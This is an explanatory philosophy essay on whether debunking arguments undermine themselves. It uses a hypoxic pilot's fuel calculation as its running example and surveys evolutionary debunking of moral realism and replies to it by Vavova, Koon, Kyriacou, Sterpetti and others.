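# Self-undermining debunking arguments: can a theory that says our thinking is corrupted justify the thinking behind it?

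## What a debunking argument is and how it can turn on itself

A debunking argument casts doubt on a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Philosophers have aimed such arguments at beliefs about morality, mathematics, colour, free will, religion and many other subjects. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, illustrates the idea with a book about events on a distant planet. You believe what you read in the book until someone convinces you that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. You then no longer have a reason to believe what you read, even though you have learned nothing new about the planet.

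In that example, the doubt is about the book, and the person who raises it relies on something else, such as a letter from the publisher. Other debunking arguments cast doubt on the thinker's own mind. Somebody might argue from psychology or evolution that human reasoning is a poor guide to truth. But the argument itself uses human reasoning, so if its conclusion is right, it seems to give very little support for that conclusion. An argument is self-undermining when accepting its conclusion removes a person's justification for its premises or steps. Philosophers disagree about which debunking arguments have this defect and what follows when one does.

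### A pilot short of oxygen

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, often illustrate the problem with hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that damages judgement without the victim noticing. The FAA's *Hypoxia* (2024), a safety brochure for pilots from the American aviation regulator, reports that the brain is affected first and that the usual sign is a loss of judgement. In altitude chambers, which reproduce the thin air of high flight, some people could not write their names legibly or sort a deck of cards by suit, but thought they were doing fine.

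The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example. Aisha is flying a small unpressurised aeroplane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She does the calculation and concludes, correctly, that she has enough. Then she notices her altitude. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation so high up get the right answer only half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

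Consider two variations on her flight. The first is ordinary debunking from outside. A ground controller who has watched her fly at 13,500 feet for fifty minutes hears her slurring her words over the radio, and he tells her that she is probably short of oxygen and no longer calculates well. Aisha has to hear and understand him, but she does not have to do any arithmetic, so her reason for distrusting the fuel calculation stays good however bad her arithmetic has become. The controller could even do the calculation for her.

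In the other variation the radio is dead and Aisha works it out alone. She reads 13,500 feet on the altimeter, subtracts the logged time at which she climbed through 12,500 feet from the time on the clock, and gets fifty minutes. She remembers the rule for private flights, also in the FAA brochure, that between 12,500 and 14,000 feet the crew must use supplemental oxygen after the first thirty minutes. She concludes that she is probably hypoxic and should not trust her arithmetic. But she used arithmetic to reach that conclusion. If her arithmetic is as bad as she now thinks, the fifty minutes might really be five, and after five minutes she would have little reason to doubt it.

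In both variations Aisha ought to descend, or put on a mask if she has one, because she loses little by taking the precaution. This leaves open what she may believe. Doing the subtraction again would not help much, since she would be relying on her arithmetic to argue that her arithmetic is reliable, which philosophers call epistemic circularity. For the same reason, she cannot infer that she is immune to thin air from the fact that she got the fuel question right.

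The two flights differ in their overlap, the faculties and principles that a debunking argument both attacks and relies on. There is almost no overlap when the controller is on the radio, but when the radio is dead the overlap includes arithmetic. The encyclopedia's own Aisha falls somewhere in between, because she only has to read a dial and remember a statistic. In its training text *Effects Of Hypoxia*, the US Navy tells its aviators to rely on the altimeter, rather than on their sensations or judgement, when deciding whether they need oxygen. This is good advice partly because reading a dial is presumably easier for an oxygen-starved brain than subtracting one time from another.

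### Faculties, defeaters and higher-order evidence

A faculty is a source of beliefs, such as perception, memory, moral intuition or reasoning. It is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces, on the matters in question, are true. The qualification is needed because at high altitude a person's eyesight may be reliable for reading dials when her arithmetic is not reliable.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, distinguish faculties that track the truth poorly, such as Aisha's arithmetic, which is right half the time, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to go wrong. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a case that illustrates anti-reliability. You solve a simple logic puzzle and feel sure of the answer, then learn that your coffee contained a drug under which 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time while feeling normal. Egan and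 Elga think that news of ordinary unreliability should make you less confident, by an amount that depends on how unreliable the faculty is and what other information you have. They think the only stable response to anti-reliability is to suspend judgement. Whichever answer you settle on, the news that you tend to be wrong counts against it.

A defeater is something you learn or believe that removes the justification for another of your beliefs. In *The Nature of Defeaters*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives an example of each of the two main kinds. In the first, you see what looks like a sheep in a field a hundred yards off and believe that it is one. The next day the owner tells you that there are no sheep in that field, only a dog that looks like one from a distance. This is a rebutting defeater, because it is inconsistent with your belief. In the second, which Plantinga takes from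 the philosopher John Pollock, you see red-looking widgets on an assembly line and believe that they are red. The superintendent then tells you that red light is shining on them to bring out hairline cracks. This is an undercutting defeater. The widgets may still be red, but you have lost your reason to think so, since they would look red whatever their colour. Pollock's *Self-Defeating Arguments* defines an undercutting defeater as a reason to deny that the evidence would be there only if the belief were true.

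Debunking arguments normally supply undercutting defeaters. Korman stresses that they cannot by themselves show the beliefs they target to be false, because a person might hold true beliefs by chance. This is easy to forget. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, quotes Descartes, who noted that people make mistakes even in simple geometry, considered himself as prone to error as anyone, and "rejected as false" all his earlier demonstrations. This may be useful as a policy for starting philosophy afresh, but the fact that people make mistakes is only a reason to stop relying on a demonstration, not a reason to think it false.

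Plantinga holds that a belief can defeat another even when the person came by it irrationally. Suppose a scholar becomes paranoid, and it comes to seem obvious to him that a friendly colleague is out to ruin his reputation. The new belief is a product of malfunction, but Plantinga holds that, given how things now seem to the scholar, he can no longer rationally believe in the colleague's good will. If Plantinga is right, pointing out that someone has bad grounds for a debunking theory does not by itself restore the beliefs that the theory defeated, at least while the person still believes the theory.

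Aisha's information about her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged one's evidence rather than about the matter itself. In Christensen's plainest example, a medical resident makes a diagnosis, and then a nurse tells him he has been awake for 36 hours. That is evidence about how well he has read the symptoms, not about what is wrong with the patient.

This differs from ordinary undercutting, as the epistemologist Richard Feldman has pointed out. Someone who learns about a red light can still see that the red appearance was a good reason for the belief, and that believing it was the proper response at the time. If Aisha takes the altitude seriously, she can't be sure that her gauges ever supported her conclusion or that believing it was the proper response. The effect also depends on who is thinking, as Christensen observes. A colleague on the ground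 who has the same charts and readings, and who also knows about Aisha's altitude, has no reason to doubt their own calculation. Some epistemologists deny that higher-order evidence should change a person's view of the original question at all, since the thinness of the air has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. If they are right, many debunking arguments fail whether or not they undermine themselves.

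Local debunking casts doubt on some of a thinker's faculties, such as moral intuition, while global debunking casts doubt on all of them. Both kinds can be self-undermining. Aisha's argument about her oxygen is local, since it casts doubt on her ability to calculate but not on her eyesight, yet it undermines itself because she calculated in making it.

### The general form

With these terms the argument and its trouble fit into a few steps:

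1. Faculty F produced a person's belief B.
2. F's origin or present condition gives no reason to expect its outputs on such matters to be true.
3. Someone who knows this, and has no other support for B, is not justified in believing B.
4. So the person, knowing this and having no other support, is not justified in believing B.
5. But F also produced the person's belief in steps 1 to 3, or the inference from them to step 4.
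6. So, by the same standard, the person is not justified in believing the debunking argument.

Steps 1 to 4 are the debunking argument itself. Korman divides such arguments into an explanatory premise, that the beliefs are not suitably connected to the facts they are about, and an epistemic premise, that the beliefs therefore lose their standing. Steps 1 and 2 roughly correspond to the explanatory premise and step 3 to the epistemic one.

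Step 5 introduces everything distinctive of self-undermining, and it needs its own support. It is false when the controller is on the radio, because he did the reasoning. Even when step 5 is true, step 6 holds only if the person has no other support for the debunking premises. If a passenger wearing an oxygen mask had checked Aisha's subtraction, step 6 would not follow.

A global debunking argument targets all our ways of forming beliefs. In *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, Machuca considers one that starts from the premise that natural selection has shaped all these ways of forming beliefs. Selection favours only survival and reproduction, and false beliefs can serve those ends as well as true ones, so our belief that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable is unjustified. Machuca then examines the objection that the debunker's belief in evolutionary theory and grasp of the inference both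 come from those same ways of forming beliefs. The argument therefore automatically applies to the beliefs it depends on, and any further evidence for its premises would have to come through the same faculties.

Korman distinguishes sceptical debunkers, who claim that certain beliefs are unjustified, from conditional debunkers, who claim only that people who hold a particular theory must regard those beliefs as unjustified. A conditional debunker might argue, for example, that anyone who takes moral facts to be independent of human minds is committed to giving up their moral beliefs. Conditional debunkers need not hold the theory themselves, and those who don't can consistently trust the faculties it puts in doubt. The problem in steps 5 and 6 then arises for the people who do hold the theory.

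### Contradiction, lost support and instability

Critics of debunking theories often treat three complaints as one: the theory contradicts itself, it loses its support, and it leaves the thinker with no stable attitude to take.

A claim is self-refuting if its truth would make it false, or if nobody can assert it without contradiction. For example, if "No statement is true" were true, it would be a true statement, and so it would be false. In general, a theory T that implies not-T is false, because if it were true, it would also be false. Aisha's conclusion, "I am short of oxygen and I calculate badly," is not self-refuting, because it consistently describes a state that pilots do get into.

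The terminology in the literature is confusing. Machuca cites the epistemologist Richard Fumerton, who calls an argument formally self-refuting when, for instance, its conclusion is inconsistent with its premises, and epistemically self-refuting when the truth of its conclusion implies that nobody has justification for accepting its premises. Machuca puts the global evolutionary argument in the epistemic class. Epistemic self-refutation is the same defect as self-undermining, and its name is misleading because such an argument does not refute anything. Pollock calls any argument "self-defeating" if it contains defeaters for some of its own steps.

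When an argument is self-undermining, its conclusion loses the support that argument gave it, but other support may be available. Suppose Aisha's radio starts working again and the controller confirms the fifty minutes. Her conclusion was poorly supported while it rested on her own subtraction, but the same conclusion is now well supported.

A theory is cognitively unstable if it cannot be both true and justifiably believed. This is a much stronger charge than saying that one argument for the theory undermines itself, because it covers every possible argument for the theory. A theory T is unstable if, for example, it implies that nobody is justified in believing T. This does not show that T is false. The theory that nobody has any justified beliefs is unstable in this way, but there is no contradiction in supposing that it is true.

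Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, describes a thinker whose cosmological evidence suggests that she is probably a conscious lump of matter that formed by chance, with random memories. Being confident of this because of that evidence would be like trusting a clock that reads 8:17 after learning that it displays random times. But if she rejects the conclusion, she can trust her memories and evidence again, and the evidence leads her back to the conclusion. She seems to have no stable position, though Elga argues that this is an illusion.

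Self-undermining does not always lead to instability. Aisha could treat her sum as a weak sign that something is wrong and be moderately confident that she is hypoxic. She would have no obvious reason to abandon that position, even if she feels that she is going in circles, from the fifty minutes to her bad arithmetic and from there to doubts about the fifty minutes. A critic who says that no attitude towards a theory is stable therefore has to rule out suspended judgement and middling confidence as well as outright belief and disbelief.

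Of the three charges, only self-refutation would show the theory false. Aisha's blood could be short of oxygen even if she argued badly for that conclusion. Like the debunker, the critic can show that a belief lacks support without showing that it is false.

### What a judge of such an argument has to ask

The questions come in a natural order, because a clear answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

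1. Which faculties and principles does the debunker cast doubt on, and which does the debunker use? If the two lists have nothing in common, the charge of self-undermining fails at once.
2. If they overlap, what exactly does the debunker lose? The conclusion may lose its support without the debunked beliefs getting theirs back.
3. How probable is the debunker's evidence if the theory is true, and how probable is it if the theory is false? What looks like a circle in words may turn out to have a definite answer in numbers.
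4. Does the doubt extend to reasoning itself? If it does, even working out the probabilities relies on the faculty in question.
5. What can someone who accepts the theory still say in its defence, for instance by narrowing it or by finding evidence that does not pass through the overlap?

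## Checking whether the argument attacks the faculties it relies on

A critic who accuses a debunker of undermining herself has to show an overlap, and it is easy to see one that isn't there. Every argument uses the arguer's mind, so any doubt about minds can look like a doubt about the argument. To find out whether the overlap is real, write two lists and compare them:

1. Write out the debunking argument in full, with each premise and each inference. Include what the debunker leaves unsaid, especially the rule that leads from "this belief came about in such a way" to "give it up".
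2. Beside each premise and inference, name the faculty that supports it and any principle that it applies. These make up the list of what the debunker uses.
3. Weaken the debunking premise as far as possible without losing the conclusion. Whatever it still casts doubt on makes up the list of what the debunker attacks.
4. Look for anything that appears on both lists.

Most mistakes come from failing to weaken the premise to what the argument needs. Suppose Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, says "I can't think straight up here." Taken literally, this covers reading the altimeter and understanding her own sentence. But she needs only the premise that she often gets long calculations wrong at this height to doubt her fuel figure, and that premise may not cover reading a dial. A critic who attacks the broader statement refutes a claim her argument doesn't need.

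Kyriacou's *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Self-Debunking?* quotes a well-known schema by the philosopher Guy Kahane, whose key premise is "Evolution is not a truth-tracking process with respect to evaluative truth." Sterpetti's *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Really Self-Defeating?* adapts the schema and drops the last five words of that premise. The original premise casts doubt only on beliefs about what is good, right or reasonable, but the shortened version casts doubt on everything that evolved minds produce, including biology.

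However, a debunker can narrow her premise only if she has a reason for the restriction that is independent of the self-undermining objection. Kyriacou imagines someone who says that evolution tracks no evaluative truths except the one the debunking argument requires. This person's only reason for the exception is the wish to escape the charge of self-undermining.

### Biology without finches

Some metaphysicians, called eliminativists, deny that there are any tables, trees or finches. On one such view there are only "simples", things without parts, and some of these are arranged table-wise or finch-wise. Some eliminativists use evolution to explain why nearly everybody disagrees with them. *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking* (Bagwell 2021) sets out the argument. According to this argument, the best explanation of your belief in ordinary objects is that evolution wired you to have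 it in the presence of matter arranged object-wise, whether or not any such objects exist, so you are not justified in keeping the belief.

The first premise comes from evolutionary theory, and Bagwell looks at what supports that theory. Finches on one Galápagos island have beaks big enough to crack the thick-shelled seeds that grow there, because in lean times the birds with bigger beaks could eat and left more offspring. The rival theory, that a creator made each species separately for its place, can explain why each kind of finch suits its island, but not why the island finches look so much like birds on the South American mainland. Descent from a mainland ancestor explains that resemblance. The question, the evidence and the explanation are all about ordinary objects such as birds, beaks, seeds and islands, so someone who gives up her beliefs about ordinary objects also gives up the comparison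 between the two theories, and with it her reason to accept the premise about evolution.

Eliminativists can answer by rewriting biology, replacing every sentence about a finch with one about simples arranged finch-wise. Trenton Merricks adds that ordinary beliefs about tables, though false, are "nearly as good as true", because something is arranged table-wise, whereas nothing is arranged unicorn-wise. This answer fits the argument, whose first premise already grants that our senses respond to matter arranged object-wise. Eliminativists attack only the further step from "matter arranged finch-wise" to "a finch".

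Bagwell replies that the rewritten theory is a different and worse theory. A law about how useful traits spread through a population covers endlessly many arrangements of particles that have little in common as particles. Bagwell argues that a theory stated at the level of simples loses this generality, so it could no longer explain how human perception evolved, which is what the debunker wanted it for. If "arranged finch-wise" can serve as a general term, it is hard to see what a biologist would miss, since no observation could distinguish a finch from simples arranged finch-wise. Bagwell argues that attempts to recover the generality this way fail. The overlap is plain when the argument is stated in everyday terms, but whether it survives the rewriting is a question about scientific explanation.

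### Explaining away the climate sceptic

Psychologists use the term "cultural cognition" for the thesis that people's values often shape their factual beliefs on politically charged subjects. McKenna, in *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, describes research which suggests that cultural background drives attitudes to global warming, among other issues. A layperson who accepts that humans are changing the climate might dismiss her neighbour's doubts by saying that he only has them because he dislikes regulation. She assumes that one may disregard a belief if the believer's values produced it. But the research is about laypeople in general, so her values may well have produced her own belief too.

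*Debunking the Climate Sceptic and the Threat of Self‐Defeat* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, defends her on three grounds. First, it is disputed whether the research has found motivated reasoning, because the data also fit explanations in which people respond rationally to what they have heard. Second, even if it has, a statistical pattern is not evidence that a particular person is biased. Third, evidence of bias is not always evidence of error. According to the article, this is especially clear for belief in human-caused climate change.

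On two of these grounds, she may keep her belief but can no longer dismiss the neighbour's as a product of bias. If the data fit rational explanations, they fit them for him too, and if a statistical pattern cannot show that she is biased, it cannot show that he is. Only the claim that bias need not mean error can treat the two of them differently. Her values may have pushed her towards a conclusion that climate scientists reached by other means, while his pushed him away from it. To say so, she has to rely on knowing what climate scientists have found, which is legitimate as long as her values did not also decide whom she counts as a scientist worth hearing. If they did, there is still an overlap, but it is in her choice of experts rather than her belief about the climate.

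### The evolutionary argument about morality

The best-known debunking arguments in recent philosophy concern morality. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street published an influential argument against realism about all evaluative claims, including moral claims and claims about what anyone has reason to do.

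Street begins by arguing that natural selection must have greatly influenced what our ancestors valued, because creatures with no inclination to protect themselves or their young tend to leave few descendants. Different conditions would have produced different values. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* quotes Darwin's guess that if people had evolved like hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Street's own example is that if we had evolved like lions, males would feel that circumstances demanded killing other males' offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them for long.

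Street then asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if those values had ended up anywhere near it. Realists can instead say that ancestors who grasped moral truths were better at surviving and reproducing. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, on which certain values spread because they made people respond to their circumstances in ways that left more descendants, with no mention of moral truth. Street concludes that realists cannot explain how anyone could have moral knowledge, and that we should therefore give up realism and keep our values.

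Richard Joyce, who published his version in the same year, illustrates it with a pill. If you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then learn that somebody slipped you a pill that produces exactly this belief, you should stop believing it until you find other evidence, even though it is true. Joyce thinks that learning where our moral sense came from should affect us in the same way, because it helped our ancestors cooperate and would have done so whether or not anything was right or wrong. He contrasts this with simple arithmetic, where being correct matters. If three lions are chasing you and two give up, you need to get the number of remaining lions right.

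In Korman's terms Street is a conditional debunker, since her target is realism, and Joyce is a sceptical one.

### The two lists for morality

*Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) defends an argument of this kind and states every premise, which makes it convenient to check here. The table gives a shortened version of each step, what the step relies on, and whether the debunker casts doubt on it. Whether she does depends on how much she attacks, so the table has three columns for that.

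| Step | What it relies on | If she attacks all evolved thinking | If she attacks all evaluative beliefs | If she attacks moral beliefs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped our moral instincts mainly for something other than true moral belief | Biology, and so perception and scientific reasoning | Overlap | No overlap | No overlap |
| If realism is true, instincts with such an origin are probably unreliable, unless another faculty confirms them | Judgement about evidence, and perhaps some idea of what morality is like | Overlap | Overlap | Disputed |
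| No other faculty can confirm our moral beliefs | Philosophical reflection on ethics | Overlap | Disputed | Disputed |
| Beliefs that the independent evidence suggests are unreliable lose their justification | A norm of reasoning | Overlap | Overlap | No overlap |
| So, if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified | Deductive reasoning | Overlap | No overlap | No overlap |

In 2011, Helen De Cruz and three co-authors argued that the broadest version undermines itself. In Sterpetti's restatement, their objection is the same one Machuca considers, that evolutionary theory is itself a product of evolved reasoning. (Plantinga presses a related charge against people who believe in both naturalism and evolution.) The first column supports the objection. But a debunker of morality does not have to say that evolved reasoning in general fails to track truth, so the objection applies to her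 only if her reasons for distrusting moral beliefs are equally good reasons for distrusting biology.

Kyriacou's charge fits the middle column and is harder to escape. Calling a belief unjustified is a normative claim, because it concerns what people ought to believe. If evolution gives us no access to normative facts, it gives us no access to facts about justification. The debunker then has no right to call moral beliefs unjustified or evolutionary theory justified. Kyriacou restricts the charge to views on which facts about justification, if there are any, are irreducible, meaning they are not just natural facts under another name.

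Kyriacou also says that Kahane's premise, that evolution does not track evaluative truth, fails its own test because it is itself evaluative. This seems to be a mistake, because the premise describes what a causal process responds to without recommending anything. The evaluative part of the argument is the rule that takes us from that premise to "not justified". And even if our beliefs about justification lack support, it doesn't follow that nothing is justified, just as doubts about Aisha's arithmetic don't show that she has no fuel. The charge is better put more modestly. The debunker needs a rule such as "give up a belief if its truth plays no part in explaining why you hold it", and selection may explain our attachment to that rule whether or not it is true.

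### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova's objection starts from the debunker's demand that we set aside the beliefs under suspicion and judge by whatever else we have. The demand is meant to rule out a common realist reply to the evolutionary argument. Many realists say that pain is bad and survival is good, and that selection inclined us to believe just that, so it led us to true beliefs. Street answers that they assume what is in question. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova compares them to a patient whose optometrist says that his colour vision may be faulty, and who replies that it must be fine because a nearby chair is blue and looks blue to him.

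Vavova then argues that, once we do this, the debunker needs to show more than that we have no independent reason to think our moral beliefs true. We have no independent reason to trust perception either, if "independent" means setting aside everything learned through the senses. Requiring us to give up every belief that lacks such a reason would be an old sceptical argument about all beliefs, and evolution would have nothing to do with it. The debunker needs a more modest rule, that we should give up beliefs if we have good reason to think them mistaken. Under this rule, the debunker must supply evidence of error.

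Suppose first that she attacks all evaluative beliefs, including beliefs about what is a reason for believing what. One of these is our belief that if every tiger so far has eaten meat, we have a reason to expect the next one to. Evidence of error is also a reason to believe something, so if we set aside all our views about reasons, we cannot recognise her evidence as evidence. If she lets us keep some of them, she needs a principled ground for keeping these but not the belief that pain is bad. She has none, because she has said that the evolutionary story undermines both equally.

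Now suppose she attacks only moral beliefs and leaves the norms of reasoning alone, as in the last column of the table. Vavova finds an overlap here as well. A belief is not discredited just because selection does not aim at truth. Selection does not aim at the truth about cliffs and tigers either, but true beliefs about them generally help a creature survive. So the debunker also needs the premise that true moral beliefs differ from adaptive ones.

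Most people find this premise obvious because of their moral beliefs. They think that nobody has a duty to have as many babies as possible, and that racial discrimination is wrong even though suspicion of people who look different may once have been adaptive. If the debunker allows no moral assumptions, she cannot use these examples, and she cannot rule out that morality is about exactly what is adaptive. If she allows some, then we may assume that pain is bad, conclude that selection gave us at least that true belief, and use such beliefs to correct the others.

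Barnett argues in *Higher-Order Defeat in Realist Moral Epistemology* that debunkers cannot consistently offer direct evidence against particular moral beliefs, because they would then be asserting the kind of claim they contest.

Vavova concludes that the evolutionary story gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, though she does not claim to have shown that they are true. She also argues more generally that we cannot learn that we are likely to be wrong about a subject without assuming something about what it is like.

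### Can you be wrong about something you know nothing about?

Koon rejects the general lesson and offers counterexamples. A child who has just heard of "morphic resonance fields" on television asks her father whether she is a good judge of where they are, and he says no. She now has reason to distrust any opinion she forms about them, although she has no idea what they are. In another example, a man with many beliefs about these fields learns that swindlers implanted those beliefs in his brain with a microchip. He should drop them and consider himself a poor judge of the subject. Koon then imagines that aliens installed our moral instincts to make us docile. Docility might really be the highest good, in which case the aliens helped us. Koon says we need not rule this out, but only avoid giving it much more weight than any other specific idea of what morality might be.

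Koon thinks evolution resembles the alien case, in that it had a different purpose, and a roulette wheel, in that tiny differences at the start lead to quite different results. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while bonobos are much more peaceful and dominated by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces this difference to gorillas, which lived on only one side of the Congo River and competed with the chimpanzees there for food. If so small a difference can change an ape's social instincts this much, ours might easily have been different.

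Vavova replies that examples of this sort rely on what we already know about the subject. If you choose the nineteenth American president by drawing one of forty-five names from a hat, you should expect to be wrong, because you already know that only one name is right and that nothing guides your hand to it. To treat evolution as such a lottery, the debunker has to assume that moral truth has no connection with what helped our ancestors survive, which is what she was supposed to show.

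The child is perhaps the clearest counterexample to Vavova's lesson, but she depends on a father who may know something about the subject, and nobody plays that role for all of morality. The aliens example is closer to what the debunker needs. Most people would lose confidence in their moral instincts on hearing about the aliens, without first asking whether docility might be the highest good. Koon explains this by saying that a great many moralities are possible and none is favoured, so the aliens probably didn't hit on the right one. Vavova can answer that spreading one's confidence over possible moralities in this way is already a view about morality. Someone who took no view would have no opinion on whether the instincts are reliable, rather than thinking them unreliable. The disputed cell in the table therefore depends on whether someone who knows nothing about a subject should treat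 the possible answers as roughly equally likely.

### Predators, duties and rules of reasoning

Debunkers who want to exempt the norms of reasoning need a reason for treating them differently from morality. The usual reason is that selection favors true beliefs about predators but not about duties. Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins turned this into a principle and named it after the Milvian Bridge, where Constantine won a battle in 312. Faith may have helped his soldiers win whether or not Christianity is true. Griffiths and Wilkins say we should trust the beliefs an evolved faculty produces when the facts helped make those beliefs useful. They hold that common sense and science, which extends common sense, pass this test, but that moral and religious beliefs do not.

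Kyriacou objects that the principle fails its own test, since nobody in the Pleistocene gained anything by believing it. This objection is weak as it stands. Nobody in the Pleistocene gained anything by believing Newton's law of gravitation either, and we trust that law because people worked it out with abilities that pass the test. But unlike Newton's law, the principle is about what it is reasonable to believe, and the ability to count lions or notice where they sleep does not obviously extend to truths of that kind.

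Street had noticed the difficulty. The habit of expecting the next tiger to be like previous tigers spread because it led to true beliefs about tigers, not because our ancestors also perceived that earlier tigers are a reason for the expectation. Koon adds that we know next to nothing about how norms of reasoning evolved, whereas there is something close to a consensus that morality evolved to help people cooperate. For the moment, then, critics have not shown that selection explains the norms as well as it explains morality. But Koon advises debunkers not to rely on this. The norms may have evolved because they helped people find out about their surroundings or because they helped members of a tribe agree with each other, and in neither case would selection have favoured them for being true.

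The two possibilities are not equally bad for the debunker, though. Her rule tells us to drop beliefs whose origin has nothing to do with their truth. If norms of reasoning evolved because they led people to the truth about their surroundings, she has some reason to expect that following them will rid her of more false beliefs than true ones, which is most of what she wants from a rule. She can check this wherever there is another way to find out the facts. For example, people who ignore a broken fuel gauge or an invented rumour do better than people who don't. This record doesn't establish that anyone ought to care about having true beliefs, or that the rule holds in areas where nobody can check the answer independently, such as morality as realists understand it.

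### Debunkers who are not realists about reasoning

The evolutionary argument threatens only those who think the facts in question are independent of us. A debunker can therefore deny that there are independent facts about what we ought to believe. Perhaps norms of reasoning come from our own commitments or practices, as constructivists hold. We can learn about those by introspection and by observing other people, and it is no mystery how evolved creatures could do that. Koon points out that most debunkers are not realists about these norms. Street is a constructivist about them, and Joyce has not taken a side. On Koon's view, the charge of inconsistency applies only to someone who debunks moral realism while remaining a realist about reasoning.

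A moral realist may still ask why she should accept a rule that the debunker regards as a human construction. Kyriacou asks what authority such rules could have over someone who prefers others, and how we could settle a disagreement about which to construct. The best answer seems to be that the realist already accepts the rule, since she would give up her belief about Waterloo if she learned about the pill.

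Koon suggests another answer for error theorists, who think that all claims about what we ought to do or believe are false. They can say that our moral and epistemic norms are both illusions, and that one would expect illusions cobbled together by selection to conflict. An error theorist who argues this way offers the conflict as evidence for her theory, and no longer claims that moral beliefs are unjustified. But she still has to treat one theory as better supported than another, which is hard to make sense of if every claim about support is false.

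If Vavova's reconstruction of the debunking argument is fair, Street's advice to keep our values and give up moral realism does not solve the problem. As Vavova observes, her reconstruction never mentions realism. It requires only that morality is about more than spreading one's genes, which most anti-realists also believe.

### Sterpetti's comparison with Gödel's theorem

Sterpetti models his defense of even the broadest kind of debunking on a dispute about mathematics. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a formal theory with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Some philosophers conclude that mathematics is not absolutely certain. The mathematician Reuben Hersh, playing devil's advocate, objected that the theorem is itself a piece of mathematics, so if mathematics is uncertain, the argument for its uncertainty is uncertain too. The philosopher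 Carlo Cellucci replied that the argument does not assume that the theorem is certain. It starts from the supposition, made only for the sake of argument, that mathematics is certain. The theorem is then used to derive that mathematics is not certain, so the supposition must be rejected.

Sterpetti treats evolution in the same way. Suppose that scientific reasoning tracks truth. Then evolutionary theory does too, and so do the debunking arguments that rest on it. But those arguments imply that scientific reasoning does not track truth. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so scientific reasoning does not track truth.

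One advantage of this form of argument is that the debunker doesn't have to assert evolutionary theory herself. She borrows it from an opponent who believes it, so she herself relies only on logic and the connecting steps. A conditional debunker argues against realists in the same way.

But the particular steps are weak. A faculty can be reliable and still get some things wrong, so even if scientific reasoning generally tracks truth, it need not have got evolution right, let alone every philosophical inference from evolution. Sterpetti's fuller version, which derives the contradiction from Gödel's theorem itself, has the same fault. It supposes that evolved abilities track truth, infers that mathematics is true and certain, and then uses the theorem to show that it is not. The theorem rules out a certain kind of proof that mathematics is free of contradiction, but mathematics could be true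 throughout without that proof. Kyriacou also objects to the conclusion, because anyone who asserts that scientific reasoning does not track truth seems to present herself as knowing it, and it is unclear by what reasoning she could know it.

Vavova has a separate answer to a conditional debunker, who attacks all evaluative beliefs but only to show that scepticism follows from realism. This debunker must still show that a realist who knows about evolution would have good reason to think herself mistaken. If the realist would have to set aside all her views about reasons to recognise such a reason, she would not have one.

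### The drugged thinker

Koon's main objection is that the charge of self-undermining would protect beliefs that nobody should protect. He imagines Eric, who has just reached conclusions on several hard moral questions he had never thought much about. Eric then learns from a label that he has taken "Stopsucarin", an invented drug that distorts all normative judgement, including judgement about what to believe, without the user noticing. Koon stipulates that the drug does not affect the ability to read the label. Eric thinks it over and decides to suspend judgement on the moral questions.

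Eric's decision seems sensible, but it relied on a norm about how to respond to evidence of impairment, and the drug distorts his grasp of such norms. If a debunking argument fails whenever it casts doubt on its own norm, then Eric's reasoning fails too, and he should go back to his new moral opinions. The same would hold for anyone who learned that all their normative judgement was impaired, however strong the evidence.

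Koon thinks the mistake comes from assuming that the moral beliefs regain their justification if the debunker loses her norm. Eric has reason to distrust both his moral judgement and his judgement about how to respond to that distrust, and the second doubt does not cancel the first. Koon thinks Eric should suspend judgement on all of it, even though Eric cannot be confident that he should. Koon suggests two ways an argument could undermine Eric's beliefs when he can no longer accept its premises. It may be enough that the argument's norm is true and seems true to him. Or the evidence on the label may undermine them, while the argument only explains what that evidence means.

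This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that finding an overlap is enough to rescue the beliefs under attack. But it does not settle the dispute with Vavova, because Eric knows something about the drug that we may not know about evolution. He knows from the label that the drug distorts normative judgement, without having to compare his moral opinions with the moral truth or assume anything about what morality is like. The evolutionary debunker has an account of where our instincts came from, and she and Vavova disagree about whether that account is evidence of distortion. If we knew in the same way that natural selection distorts moral judgement, Koon would be right about both cases.

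### Giving up conciliationism

Much of the trouble comes from the demand that we set aside the beliefs in question. This demand is part of conciliationism, the view that people who disagree with someone equally well informed and capable should move towards the other's opinion or suspend judgement. In doing so, they must disregard the reasoning that led to the disagreement. A debunker might therefore drop conciliationism and adopt what the philosopher Thomas Kelly calls the total evidence view. On this view, what you should believe depends on all your evidence, both original and higher-order. Nobody would have to set anything aside, so Vavova's dilemma could not arise.

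On the total evidence view, a debunker who offers evolution as evidence that our moral faculties are unreliable has to show that it outweighs the moral evidence, including whatever supports the belief that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. The evolutionary evidence might outweigh the evidence for a hesitant opinion about how much people owe to distant strangers. It is much less likely to outweigh all the evidence that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and the debunker wanted to undermine both beliefs.

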